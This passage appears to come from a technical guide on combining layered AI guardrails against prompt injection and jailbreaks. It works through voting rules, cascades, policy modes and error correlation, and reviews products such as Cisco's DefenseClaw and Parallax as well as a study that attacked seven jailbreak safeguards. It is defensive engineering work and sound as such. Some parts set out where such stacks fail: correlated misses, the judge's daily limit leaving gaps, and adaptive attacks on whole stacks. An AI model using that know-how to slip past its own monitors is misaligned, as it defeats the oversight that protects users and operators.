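
### Weights from measured error rates

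The Core Rule Set's points reflect its developers' judgement of severity. An operator who has measured each layer's error rates can calculate the weights instead, with a rule that Chair and Varshney derived in 1986 for systems with several sensors.

Suppose layer *i* votes block on a share *Dᵢ* of attacks and a share *Fᵢ* of legitimate requests. A block vote from it is *Dᵢ*/*Fᵢ* times as likely for an attack as for a legitimate request. This number is the vote's likelihood ratio. For an allow vote, the ratio is (1 − *Dᵢ*)/(1 − *Fᵢ*), which is below 1 for any useful layer. If the layers' errors are independent, the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. The weights are therefore

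weight of a block vote = ln(*Dᵢ* / *Fᵢ*)

weight of an allow vote = ln((1 − *Dᵢ*) / (1 − *Fᵢ*)).

The stack blocks the request if the total is at least ln *T*. With *b* for the base rate,

*T* = ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (cost of blocking a legitimate request / cost of missing an attack).

The rule gives the largest weights to the most reliable sensors, as *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) explains. In *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*, Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) describe why a likelihood-ratio test is the best choice. No other rule using the same votes can catch more attacks without increasing the false-positive rate.

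A system might have three layers that all check for prompt injection. One is a classifier with a high cut-off, which misses many attacks but rarely raises a false alarm. The other two are judge models that catch more attacks but flag a fifth of legitimate requests.

| Layer | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Weight of a block vote | Weight of an allow vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier | 60% | 0.1% | +6.4 | −0.9 |
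| Judge A | 80% | 20% | +1.4 | −1.4 |
| Judge B | 80% | 20% | +1.4 | −1.4 |

The total is 3.6 if the classifier votes block and both judges vote allow, but 1.9 if the votes are reversed. A majority vote would allow the first request and block the second, although the evidence of an attack is almost six times as strong for the first.

Suppose one request in a thousand is an attack, and missing an attack is as bad as wrongly blocking 100 legitimate requests. *T* is about 10, and ln *T* is 2.3. The stack blocks the first request and allows the second. At this threshold, the classifier's vote determines the result in every case, because the judges' votes can't bring the total up to 2.3 when the classifier votes to allow, or below 2.3 when it votes to block.

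In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, the weighted rule catches 60 attacks and blocks about 100 legitimate requests. A majority vote catches 83 attacks but blocks about 4,030 legitimate requests. If each missed attack counts as much as 100 wrongly blocked requests, the weighted rule's errors add up to about 4,100 and the majority vote's to about 5,700. If a missed attack counted as much as 1,000 wrongly blocked requests, ln *T* would fall to about zero, and block votes from both judges would be enough without the classifier.

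Warn votes are weighted the same way. The classifier in the earlier cut-off example voted warn on 20% of attacks and 2.5% of legitimate requests, so its warn vote has a likelihood ratio of 8 and a weight of 2.1. Its block vote has a weight of 4.9. A layer that abstains because it doesn't apply gets a weight of zero, since its abstention isn't evidence for or against an attack.

The main difficulty is getting the detectors' error rates. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* points out that these are often unknown in practice and proposes estimating them by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of the others. That could help when all the guardrails look for the same thing, but it would mark a specialized guardrail as wrong whenever it caught an attack that the others couldn't detect.

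The base rate and the costs are often uncertain too. *Active Authentication on Mobile Devices* (2015) describes a system that uses Chair and Varshney's rule to check whether the person using a phone is still its owner. The probabilities needed to calculate the threshold weren't available, so the researchers set it from considerations such as a fixed false-alarm rate. A guardrail operator can set the threshold for the total this way too, just as they would set a single layer's block cut-off.

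If a layer raises no false alarms in a small test, its measured *F* is zero, which would give its block vote an infinite weight. It is safer to set *F* to the highest false-positive rate that the test can't rule out.

The weights are also wrong if the layers tend to make the same mistakes, because the formula counts the same evidence more than once. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends the rule to this case, but the extended rule requires knowing the correlations within every pair and larger group of layers.

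### Cascades

A cascade runs the fastest stages first. Bhavsar suggests starting with pattern matching and written rules, which take less than 5 milliseconds each. Detectors that compare meaning take 10–30 milliseconds, trained classifiers 15–50, and a small language model acting as judge 25–150. All five stages together could take up to 240 milliseconds, which is more than the 200 he allows for the whole set of guardrails. Running them at the same time would take no longer than the slowest stage, but every request would then go through the judge.

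If the early stages can only block a request or pass it on, the cascade makes the same decisions as a veto, so it has the same false-positive rate. It saves money only on requests that an early stage blocks. Since most traffic is legitimate, most requests still reach the judge.

A cascade saves much more if an early stage can also clear a request. The classifier from the cut-off example votes block on 65% of attacks and 0.5% of legitimate requests, and votes warn on another 20% of attacks and 2.5% of legitimate requests. In a hypothetical cascade, only the warn cases go to a judge that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests.

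detection rate = 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 83%

false-positive rate = 0.005 + 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.6%

If the judge checked every request and either layer could block, detection would be 96.5% and the false-positive rate 5.5%. The cascade runs the judge on only about one request in 40, which avoids most of the judge's false alarms. But the judge never checks the 15% of attacks that the classifier clears. The calculation assumes the judge is as accurate on uncertain requests as on ordinary ones, but uncertain requests are probably harder.

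Viswanathan and Varshney showed that, for two detectors with independent observations, the best serial arrangement does at least as well as the best parallel one. The second detector in their proof uses its own observation and the first one's decision, which suggests giving the judge the classifier's vote as well as the request. However, their second detector examines every case, so the result doesn't cover a cascade that clears requests early. With more detectors, the parallel arrangement can do considerably better. A serial arrangement also accumulates delays, and its performance drops sharply if a link in the middle fails.

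### Layers that test for different hazards

The theory behind vote counts and weights comes from work on sensors that all observe the same event. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic system as a group of sensors that each decide separately whether one phenomenon is present. The phone system mentioned above fits this description because its four inputs, though as different as writing style and location, all bear on whether the person using the phone is its owner. Several prompt-injection detectors reading the same email also fit it.

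Many guardrail stacks combine guardrails that check for different things, so a majority vote can overrule the only one designed to catch a given problem. Suppose an email agent has three prompt-injection detectors, a check on recipients and a scanner that looks for passwords in outgoing mail. A user asks the agent to send some notes to a colleague, forgetting that they contain a password. The three detectors correctly vote allow because there is no injection, and the recipient check votes allow because the colleague is a permitted recipient. Only the scanner votes block, so under majority rule the agent sends the password.

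All four allow votes were correct for what each layer checks, but the majority rule counted them as four votes that the email contained no password. Adding another good injection detector would make the stack no better at stopping leaks and would leave the scanner even further outvoted. Requiring a unanimous vote to block is worse, because the email would be blocked only if the layers that can't detect passwords also voted to block it.

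Weights don't solve the problem if the operator measures them on a mixture of attacks. Suppose, ignoring the recipient check, that each injection detector catches 90% of injections and flags 1% of everything else, while the scanner catches 95% of leaks and flags 0.1% of everything else. If the test set has nine injections for every leak, each detector appears to catch 81% of attacks and the scanner only 9.6%.

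Chair and Varshney's formula then gives the scanner's block vote a likelihood ratio of 96 and each detector's allow vote a ratio of 0.19. When the scanner votes block and all three detectors vote allow, the product is 0.67, so the stack would treat a detected password as slight evidence that the request is legitimate. The correct ratio is about 95, because an injection detector is just as likely to vote allow on a leak as on a legitimate request, and its vote should barely change the result.

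The error comes from assuming that the votes are independent. Among the attacks in the test set, they depend strongly on one another, because the injection detectors can nearly never recognise a request that triggers the scanner.

To find out which layers' votes to combine, the operator can measure each layer's detection rate separately for each kind of attack. If a layer flags leaks just as often as it flags legitimate requests, its vote has a likelihood ratio of 1 for leaks and should not count toward detecting them.

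### Voting within a hazard, with a veto across hazards

An operator can combine the layers in two steps. The votes of all the layers that test for one hazard go into a single verdict on that hazard, by *k* of *n* or by weights. The stack then blocks the request if any hazard's verdict is block. If *F*ₕ is the false-positive rate for hazard *h*, and errors are independent across hazards,

false-positive rate of the stack = 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₘ)

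for *m* hazards. Suppose each of the three injection detectors catches 80% of injections and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate requests, while the false-positive rate is 0.1% for the scanner and 0.5% for the recipient check. Requiring two of the three detectors to agree gives a false-positive rate of 0.7% for injection and 1.3% for the stack. A veto for all five layers would block 14.8% of legitimate requests. The two-step rule catches 90% of injections instead of the veto's 99%, but the scanner can still stop a leak by itself.

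The veto across hazards still lets false positives add up, only more slowly. A stack that tests for 20 hazards with a false-positive rate of 0.5% each would block 9.5% of legitimate requests. If only one layer tests for a hazard, every false alarm from that layer blocks a request. The operator can raise that layer's cut-off, add another layer for the same hazard, or have a person confirm its block votes.

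Grouping the layers also takes judgement. "Prompt injection" covers plain instructions in an email, instructions hidden in encoded text and instructions in another language. If only one of three detectors can decode encoded text and the rule requires two votes, the other two will outvote it on the attacks it was added to catch. Splitting the group prevents this, but if the operator splits every group until each has one layer, the result is an ordinary veto.

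A layer that tests for several hazards, such as a judge that checks for injection, leaks and unauthorised actions, should return a separate vote for each, because the stack can't match a single block vote to a hazard. Products that return only an overall verdict don't fit the scheme well. The operator can give such a layer a veto, but then all of its false positives become false positives of the whole stack.

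Separating the hazards can also hide weak signs of a single attack. In the accountant's email, the classifier voted warn because of the text and the policy check voted warn because of the recipient. Those are different hazards, but an attacker who injects an instruction to steal a file will often set off both. If the judge were unavailable, neither verdict alone would block the request. A warning threshold that counts across hazards, like the one in the combiner, would catch some of these cases, but it would also block legitimate requests that look slightly unusual in two unrelated ways.

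## Strict, balanced and permissive modes, with worked numbers

A policy mode is a named setting of the combining rule. No standard defines "strict", "balanced" or "permissive", and the words refer to quite different settings in different products. The working definitions here apply to layers that vote allow, warn or block. This section also includes the veto alone for comparison.

| Mode | Blocks a request when |
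|---|---|
| Strict | any layer votes block or warn |
| Balanced | one layer votes block, or two vote warn |
| Veto alone | one layer votes block; warnings don't count |
| Permissive | two layers vote block; warnings don't count |

In the combiner from the previous section, strict mode sets the warning threshold to one and balanced mode sets it to two. The veto used by itself has no warning threshold. Permissive mode also needs a code change, because one block vote must no longer be enough to block.

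The accountant's email received the votes allow, warn, block and warn. Strict mode, balanced mode and the veto would all block the request, while permissive mode would let it through with a warning. The legitimate request that received the same votes would be treated the same way.

Like a majority vote, permissive mode would let a leaked password through if only one layer can detect it. The two-step rule from the previous section avoids this by requiring two votes only among layers that test for the same hazard. The calculation below assumes all four layers test for the same hazard.

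### The calculation for four layers

Each of the four layers votes with these probabilities, and the layers' votes are independent.

| | Block | Warn | Allow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Legitimate request | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Attack | 50% | 20% | 30% |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short. For each mode, the probability of blocking a request is easiest to calculate as one minus the probability that the request gets through.

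In strict mode, a request gets through only if all four layers vote allow.

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.95⁴ = 1 − 0.8145 = 18.5%

detection rate = 1 − 0.30⁴ = 1 − 0.0081 = 99.2%

Balanced mode also lets a request through if one layer votes warn and the other three vote allow. Any of the four layers could be the one that warns, so the probability of this case has a factor of 4.

false-positive rate = 1 − (0.95⁴ + 4 × 0.04 × 0.95³) = 1 − (0.8145 + 0.1372) = 4.8%

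detection rate = 1 − (0.30⁴ + 4 × 0.20 × 0.30³) = 1 − (0.0081 + 0.0216) = 97.0%

Under the veto alone, a request gets through if no layer votes to block it. Each layer votes to block 1% of legitimate requests and 50% of attacks.

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

detection rate = 1 − 0.50⁴ = 93.8%

Permissive mode also lets a request through when exactly one layer votes block, which makes it the binomial formula with *k* = 2.

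false-positive rate = 1 − (0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³) = 1 − (0.96060 + 0.03881) = 0.06%

detection rate = 1 − (0.50⁴ + 4 × 0.50 × 0.50³) = 1 − (0.0625 + 0.25) = 68.8%

In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, these rates give the following average counts.

| Mode | Attacks blocked (of 100) | Legitimate requests blocked (of 99,900) | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 99.2 | 18,531 | 0.5% |
| Balanced | 97.0 | 4,827 | 2.0% |
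| Veto alone | 93.8 | 3,936 | 2.3% |
| Permissive | 68.8 | 59 | 54% |

In strict mode, about one in 188 blocked requests is an attack. Permissive mode is the only mode where most blocks are correct, but it misses nearly a third of the attacks.

The differences are larger for an agent that makes many requests per task. If a task takes twenty requests and errors are independent, strict mode would interrupt 98% of legitimate tasks, balanced mode 63%, the veto alone 55% and permissive mode about 1%. At these error rates, a long-running agent would be close to unusable in any mode except permissive, even though a 1% rate of false block votes sounds low.

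### How much a single vote proves

The modes are easier to compare if the same requests are sorted by the votes they receive.

| Votes | Legitimate requests | Attacks | Blocked by |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Four allow | 81,369 | 0.8 | no mode |
| One warn, three allow | 13,704 | 2.2 | strict |
| Two or more warn, no block | 890 | 3.3 | strict, balanced |
| One block | 3,877 | 25.0 | strict, balanced, veto alone |
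| Two or more block | 59 | 68.8 | all |

Nearly three quarters of strict mode's false positives are requests with one warn vote and three allow votes. That pattern occurs in 13.7% of legitimate requests but only 2.2% of attacks. A warn vote is five times as likely for an attack as for a legitimate request, but each of the three allow votes is only about a third as likely. Strict mode blocks these requests even though the four votes together are evidence that they are legitimate.

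A lone block vote is also weak evidence of an attack. An attack is only 1.6 times as likely as a legitimate request to produce one block and three allows, but 2.5 times as likely to produce two warns and two allows. So with these layers, the warning threshold in balanced mode is based on slightly better evidence than the veto is.

This comparison applies only to layers that test for the same hazard, so a password scanner's lone block vote keeps its full weight.

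The veto and permissive mode are far apart in the table, and an operator could fill the gap with a rule that blocks when one layer votes block and at least one other votes block or warn. Calculated the same way, this rule has a detection rate of 88.4% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Compared with the veto, it blocks about 3,400 fewer legitimate requests and misses about five more attacks. It is also easy to explain to users, since a second layer also flagged every blocked request.

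### Changing the warning threshold and the warn rate

The number of false positives added by counting warnings depends on how often the layers warn about legitimate requests. The next table gives the false-positive rate for three warning thresholds. One block vote is still enough to block a request, and each layer still votes to block 1% of legitimate requests.

| Legitimate requests on which each layer warns | Threshold of one (strict) | Threshold of two (balanced) | Threshold of three |
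|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 7.8% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| 4% | 18.5% | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 37.3% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 61.0% | 21.6% | 6.6% |

The false-positive rate stays at 3.9% for the veto alone and 0.06% for permissive mode in every row, because neither counts warnings. In strict mode, the rate rises almost in step with the warn rate. In balanced mode, it hardly changes at first, because two layers seldom warn about the same legitimate request by chance, but then it climbs quickly.

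With the original attack rates, a threshold of three catches 94.9% of attacks, compared with 97.0% for a threshold of two and 93.8% for the veto alone. It blocks about 25 more legitimate requests in 100,000 than the veto does and stops about one more attack. In a stack of four layers, a threshold of three therefore adds very little protection, though it also blocks few additional legitimate requests.

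Warnings help only if the layers warn about attacks they don't block. If each layer voted warn on 5% of attacks instead of 20%, and allow on 45%, balanced mode would catch 94.1%, barely more than the veto.

In this example, making the layers warn less often would do little to reduce the number of legitimate requests that balanced mode blocks. It blocks 4.8% of them, and 3.9 percentage points of that come from block votes, which would remain even if the layers never warned.

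Raising the layers' block cut-offs helps more. Suppose the higher cut-offs turn 90% of the false block votes into warnings, so each layer votes block on 0.1% of legitimate requests and warn on 4.9%. Suppose they also turn some correct block votes into warnings, so the rates for attacks become 40% block and 30% warn. Balanced mode's false-positive rate then falls from 4.8% to 1.7%. Its detection rate falls only from 97% to 96%, because many of the attacks that lose a block vote still get two warnings.

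The same change does nothing in strict mode, which treats warn and block votes alike. In permissive mode, it cuts detection from 68.8% to 52.5%. Cut-offs that an operator sets for one mode may therefore not suit another.

For a classifier whose scores overlap heavily, a higher block cut-off would lose far more attacks than in this example.

### Adding or losing a layer

All these modes count votes, so their error rates depend on how many layers vote. If the tool-call check abstains and three layers remain, strict mode still catches 97.3% of attacks and balanced mode 91.9%, but permissive mode's catch rate drops from 68.8% to 50%.

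An outage has the same effect. The operator can reduce it by setting a failed layer to vote warn or block, although a warn vote changes nothing in permissive mode. If the failed layer votes block, permissive mode needs only one more block vote, so it works like the veto until the outage ends.

Adding layers makes every mode block more. With eight layers of the same quality, strict mode would block a third of legitimate requests and balanced mode would block 11%. Permissive mode would catch 96.5% of attacks and block 0.3% of legitimate requests. On these figures, permissive mode with eight layers catches almost as many attacks as balanced mode with four, and has about one eighteenth of the false positives.

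That result requires eight layers that make mistakes independently, which few operators could assemble. But the comparison shows that an operator can't tell much about a mode's error rates from its name without also knowing the number of layers. An operator who adds a layer should measure both rates again, even if the mode stays the same.

### How products use the names

A product's mode can change the cut-offs at which layers vote, which rules are active, or the rule that combines the results, and you can't tell from the mode's name alone which of these it changes.

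Google's CX Agent Studio, a tool for building customer-service agents, has relaxed, balanced and strict safety levels. According to Google Cloud's *Guardrails*, relaxed favours flexible answers and low latency, balanced favours safe and natural conversation, and strict favours "deep harm filtering". Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, the developer reference for these guardrails, lists a separate blocking threshold for each kind of harmful content, such as hate speech or harassment. The safety levels therefore probably change these thresholds, although the reference doesn't give the thresholds for each level.

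The levels cover only harmful content. In Google Cloud's product, prompt injection protection, lists of forbidden phrases and the operator's own rules each have a separate switch. Moving the safety level from balanced to strict should therefore not change how the product handles an email written to make the agent ignore its instructions.

In Slack, the content filter setting (maximum, default or none) changes which rules are active. The default is meant to block prompt attacks, violent language, hate speech, sexual content and other illegal activity. Maximum adds a filter against profiling employees, for instance by performance or a legally protected characteristic such as religion, but doesn't strengthen protection from prompt injection. Choosing none turns off all these filters but leaves Slack's other guardrails on, including one that screens links for phishing.

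PyPI's *LLM FFW* documents a library that scans text with fixed rules and has policies named balanced, strict and audit. Each policy sets an action for each kind of finding, and the strongest action across all the findings becomes the decision. The combining rule is therefore the same under every policy. The balanced policy mostly edits text. For example, it removes a payment-card number and forwards the rest of the message. Counting only blocked requests would miss many of this policy's interventions.

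"Permissive" already has an established meaning in computer security. In SELinux and TOMOYO Linux, two access-control systems for the Linux operating system, permissive mode logs actions that the policy would deny but still allows them. An administrator who knows those systems could assume that a permissive guardrail stack won't interrupt legitimate work, but permissive mode as defined here still blocks. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, since someone who expects a permissive mode to stop the clearest attacks might switch on one that stops nothing. Some products avoid the problem by using another word. CSG's *Guardrails*, for example, lists filter profiles named analysis, balanced and strict.

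### DefenseClaw's three policies

Cisco's DefenseClaw, a gateway that checks the prompts, answers and tool calls of AI agents, has policies named permissive, default and strict. Each finding has a severity from low to critical. Cisco's *Defaults* gives these settings.

| | Permissive | Default | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest severity that blocks | critical | critical | medium |
| Lowest severity that raises an alert | high | medium | low |
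| Weight given to Cisco AI Defense, a separate scanning service | advisory | full | full |
| Human approval | off | off | on, for high severity and above |

Most of these differences are changes to cut-offs. The gateway appears to compare the highest severity that any scanner reports with the cut-offs, judging by the component names in Cisco's *Writing Rego*. That is the "most restrictive vote" rule from the previous section, so no number of medium findings would add up to a block under the default policy. The permissive policy also changes how the gateway combines results, by letting an advisory verdict from Cisco AI Defense raise an alert but not block.

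DefenseClaw also has rule packs, which contain the patterns it searches for and the instructions for an optional judge model. These packs are named permissive, default and strict too, but changing the policy doesn't change the pack, so an operator who wants both to be strict has to switch both.

It isn't clear how much the packs differ. Cisco's *Rule packs* describes strict as adding rules and permissive as a subset, yet it lists 128 rules in every pack, with the same number in each category. Cisco's list of defaults describes a strict pack with tighter patterns, a judge that reacts to weaker evidence, stricter settings for sensitive tools, and no suppressions. Suppressions are exceptions for findings or actions known to be harmless. The judge is off unless the operator enables it, but the other differences could affect a standard installation. However, Cisco's list of rules counts no suppressions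 in any of the three packs.

Cisco's documents also give different defaults for the block cut-off. The list of defaults puts it at critical, while Cisco's *Tuning* and *Actions matrix* put it at high. Of the 128 rules in Cisco's list, 46 are critical, 67 high, 9 medium and 6 low. A cut-off of critical therefore lets 46 rules block a request, and lowering it to high raises that number to 113.

The disagreement may therefore matter more than the choice between default and strict. If the default cut-off is high, the strict policy adds only nine blocking rules. One of these matches US phone numbers, so an email agent using the strict policy might block a message because the sender's signature includes one.

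A third discrepancy is in how Cisco's documents handle findings that don't lead straight to a block. In *Policies*, a high-severity finding means deny and a medium one means ask, so a person must approve the action. In the matrix, a medium finding produces a warning and the response goes through. In the tutorial *First guardrail*, a critical finding leads to a block and a high one requires approval. Approval is off by default, which may explain part of the difference.

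Cisco calls DefenseClaw's permissive rule pack an "observe-only baseline", which is close to what Linux administrators would expect "permissive" to mean. But the permissive policy has the same block cut-off as the default policy, and a separate switch between "observe" and "action" determines whether the gateway enforces its blocks. An operator who wants a trial without blocking should set that switch to "observe" and not rely on the word "permissive". Sending one harmless test request for each severity would also show how the installed version handles it.

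### Parallax

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) reports results for two settings of Parallax, a design for AI agents that puts a validator between the agent and its tools. The validator first applies written policies. It then runs a set of pattern rules alongside a trained classifier, and either can block the action. Some actions go on to a language model judge, and a few reach a person.

| | Attacks blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
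|---|---:|---:|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The test bypassed the agent's model and sent tool calls directly to the validator, as a fully compromised agent might. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests therefore did not affect the guardrails' results.

The two settings use the same combining rule but differ in which actions the classifier checks. Maximum security runs the classifier on every kind of action. The default skips it for seven kinds, including writing and deleting files, sending email and making web requests. Those actions go to the judge instead, and the pattern rules still apply to them.

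Fokou chose the seven because the classifier kept flagging legitimate examples of them. Trained on prompt-injection text, it mistook ordinary file contents and email bodies for injections. This kind of error accounted for 14 of the 18 wrongly blocked actions. Each had a confidence of 1.00, so a higher cut-off could not have prevented them, and skipping the classifier was the only quick remedy.

The other four false positives came from the judge, on shell commands that follow the same path in both settings. Fokou attributes them to the judge's answers varying between runs. That means the setting itself caused 14 false positives out of 50, or 28%. It also means the default's false-positive rate of zero was partly luck, because the same four blocks in that run would have raised it to 8%.

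The difference in detection is just as uncertain. Maximum security caught three attacks that the default missed: the deletion of a temporary file, a web request to a plausible address, and a command that lists environment variables, which often contain passwords. The default skips the classifier for the first two kinds of action, but not for shell commands like the third, so the setting probably doesn't explain why maximum security caught that one. Excluding it, maximum security stopped two more attacks than the default, out of 280.

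The default was also tuned after testing exposed gaps in the first version of its policy, such as files that hold credentials. Fokou closed the gaps with new rules, added 17 patterns for dangerous shell commands, and then reported the results above. The paper doesn't describe a separate set of attacks kept back for the final test, so the 98.9% measures how well the system stops attacks much like those used to tune it. New attacks would probably get through more often.

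Fifty legitimate actions are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. Even if the stack wrongly blocks none of them, its true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, that would mean about 5,800 wrongly blocked requests and a precision below 2%. The true rate could also be zero, which would make the precision 100%, and the test can't distinguish between these cases.

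At maximum security, the stack wrongly blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions, or 36%. The true rate for similar actions is probably between about 24% and 50%, and even the low end is too high for most work. At 36%, the stack would block about 36,000 legitimate requests in the same traffic, nearly twice as many as strict mode in the four-layer example.

The default setting also depends heavily on the judge, which by default can make only 100 evaluations a day. Writing files and sending email are among an agent's most common actions, and each one that the written policies don't settle uses one evaluation. A busy agent could reach the limit by midday. Fokou says the system then falls back on the written policies, the pattern rules and the classifier, but the default setting turns the classifier off for these seven kinds of action. An operator would need to test whether the validator then blocks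 all such actions or allows whatever the pattern rules miss.

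## When layers make the same mistakes

The four-layer calculations assumed that the layers' errors are independent, which is usually the weakest assumption in such a calculation. A disguise that gets an attack past a classifier may also get it past a judge model, and a legitimate email about phishing can set off both.

### The two-layer formula

Suppose one layer misses a share *p*₁ of attacks, another misses a share *p*₂, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. Then

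chance that both miss an attack = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attacks. It is negative if an attack that gets past one layer is less likely than average to get past the other. The formula is exact because it only rearranges the definition of correlation for events that either happen or don't.

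Two layers that each miss half of all attacks will both miss 25% of them if their misses are independent. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.6, the share that both miss rises by 0.6 × 0.25, or 15 percentage points, to 40%. Letting either layer veto then blocks 60% of attacks instead of 75%.

False alarms follow the same formula, with false-positive rates in place of miss rates. If each layer flags 5% of legitimate requests, both flag the same request 0.25% of the time when they are independent and 3.1% of the time at *r* = 0.6. A veto blocks any request that either layer flags, so at *r* = 0.6 it blocks 5% + 5% − 3.1% = 6.9% of legitimate requests.

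| Rule | Correlation | Attacks blocked | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One layer alone | – | 50% | 5% |
| Veto | 0 | 75% | 9.75% |
| Veto | 0.6 | 60% | 6.9% |
| Both layers must vote block | 0 | 25% | 0.25% |
| Both layers must vote block | 0.6 | 40% | 3.1% |

As the correlation rises, both rules behave more like a single layer. A veto catches fewer attacks because the layers miss more of the same ones, but it also blocks fewer legitimate requests because their false alarms overlap. A rule that requires agreement catches more attacks than it would with independent layers but loses its main advantage, the low false-positive rate. In 100,000 requests with 100 attacks, it would block 25 attacks and 250 legitimate requests if the layers were independent, but 40 attacks and about 3,100 legitimate requests at *r* = 0.6. Its precision would fall from 9% to 1.3%.

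Permissive mode has the same weakness. Its false-positive rate of 0.06% was calculated for four independent layers that each vote to block 1% of legitimate requests. If the false alarms from two of those layers had a correlation of 0.6, that pair alone would block 0.6% of legitimate requests, ten times the earlier rate.

An operator has to measure the correlation between layers' misses on attacks and the correlation between their false alarms on legitimate requests separately. In a sample that mixes attacks and legitimate requests, any two useful layers look correlated because both vote to block attacks more often.

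When one layer is much better than the other, the correlation between their misses can also be low even if the weaker layer misses every attack the stronger one misses. If *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate and *p*₂ the larger, the correlation cannot exceed √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))). For layers that miss 10% and 50% of attacks, the limit is 0.33. At that value, the weaker layer catches none of the attacks the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection under a veto.

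### Why errors coincide

Software engineers met this problem long before language models had guardrails. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes early attempts to make software reliable by having separate teams write several versions of the same program. If two versions each fail once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Experiments found that the failures were strongly correlated, so the combined systems were much less reliable than they would have been with independent failures, though still a lot more reliable on average than a single version.

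Littlewood and Strigini applied the same theory to pairs of intrusion detectors. In their model, the two detectors' misses are independent for any given attack, but some attacks are harder to detect than others. The chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates across attacks, which is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other.

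Suppose half of all attacks are easy and half are hard, and each of two layers misses 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. Each layer then misses 50% of attacks overall. If their misses are independent within each group, 1% of easy attacks and 81% of hard ones get past both layers, or 41% of all attacks. The correlation between the layers' misses is 0.64, even though they need not share any code, training data or model. If each layer were instead strong on the half where the other is weak, only 9% of attacks would get past both, compared with 25% if the layers' misses were independent across all attacks.

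The two layers with the best individual scores may therefore not make the best pair. Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring each detector separately for each type of attack and choosing detectors with complementary weaknesses. For any one type, the joint miss rate can't exceed the lower of the two layers' miss rates, however correlated their misses are. In the example, that limit is 10% for the complementary pair and 50% for the pair that shares a weakness.

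*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often guardrails that check agents' actions make the same mistakes. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, including 560 that a guardrail should block. Two judge models each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their misses were independent, 1.1% would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. A set of pattern rules missed 13.4%, and 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

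Yang also converts a joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates).

For those two judges, the result is 1.3. Across all pairs in the main comparison, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules paired with one judge were equivalent to between 1.8 and 2.1.

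It is less clear whether buying the judges from different vendors would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. But its main measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. A guardrail that misses an attack has only one possible wrong answer, so the result may not apply. Yang found no advantage from mixing vendors when comparing only judges with reliable records of which model had answered.

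The good result for pattern rules also calls for caution. The developers had tuned the rules on one part of the data and added more after seeing failures on another. On a third part, which covered cloud services and similar systems, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish independence, because the margins of error were too wide. The test also included no attacker who adapted to the guardrails, and anyone who evades the rules faces only the judge.

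### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked seven jailbreak safeguards, first one at a time and then together. Their main target was Vicuna-7B, and they repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat. Both are open-weight models from 2023, and Vicuna is easier to jailbreak. They used 100 harmful requests, 100 benign prompts written to match them, and 400 more benign prompts from OR-Bench, a collection for measuring needless refusals.

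One safeguard was a guard model that checked both prompts and answers. Two were probes, simple classifiers that read the target model's internal activations. Two filters looked for improbable wording and unusual tokens. Another safeguard added a system prompt that encourages refusal. The last sent the model several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returned either a refusal or a compliant answer, whichever the model gave more often.

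In three separate runs, an automated attack searched for wording that would get each harmful request past each safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Question | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard get the same harmful requests past both? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed |
| Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt? | Give every safeguard the same attack prompts |
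| How often does an attack on the whole stack succeed? | Attack the assembled stack |

The two-layer formula applies only when both layers receive the same prompt. Two safeguards can each fail against a prompt written to defeat them individually and still protect well together, if no single prompt gets past both. Neither comparison of individual safeguards predicts what happens when an attacker adapts to the whole stack.

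When Alotaibi and Ahmed compared which harmful requests got through, the correlations between safeguards other than the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These figures do not necessarily show that the safeguards share weaknesses, because similar correlations appeared with no safeguard in place. The search has a random element, so the researchers ran it three times on the unprotected model. Results from pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.620, because the model complies with some requests much more readily than others.

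Five of the 21 pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, by at most 0.026. The three estimates used for the baseline ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair was distinguishably above it. When a human reader's labels replaced the automatic ones on the responses the reader had checked, the baseline was 0.594, and no pair without the guard model exceeded it.

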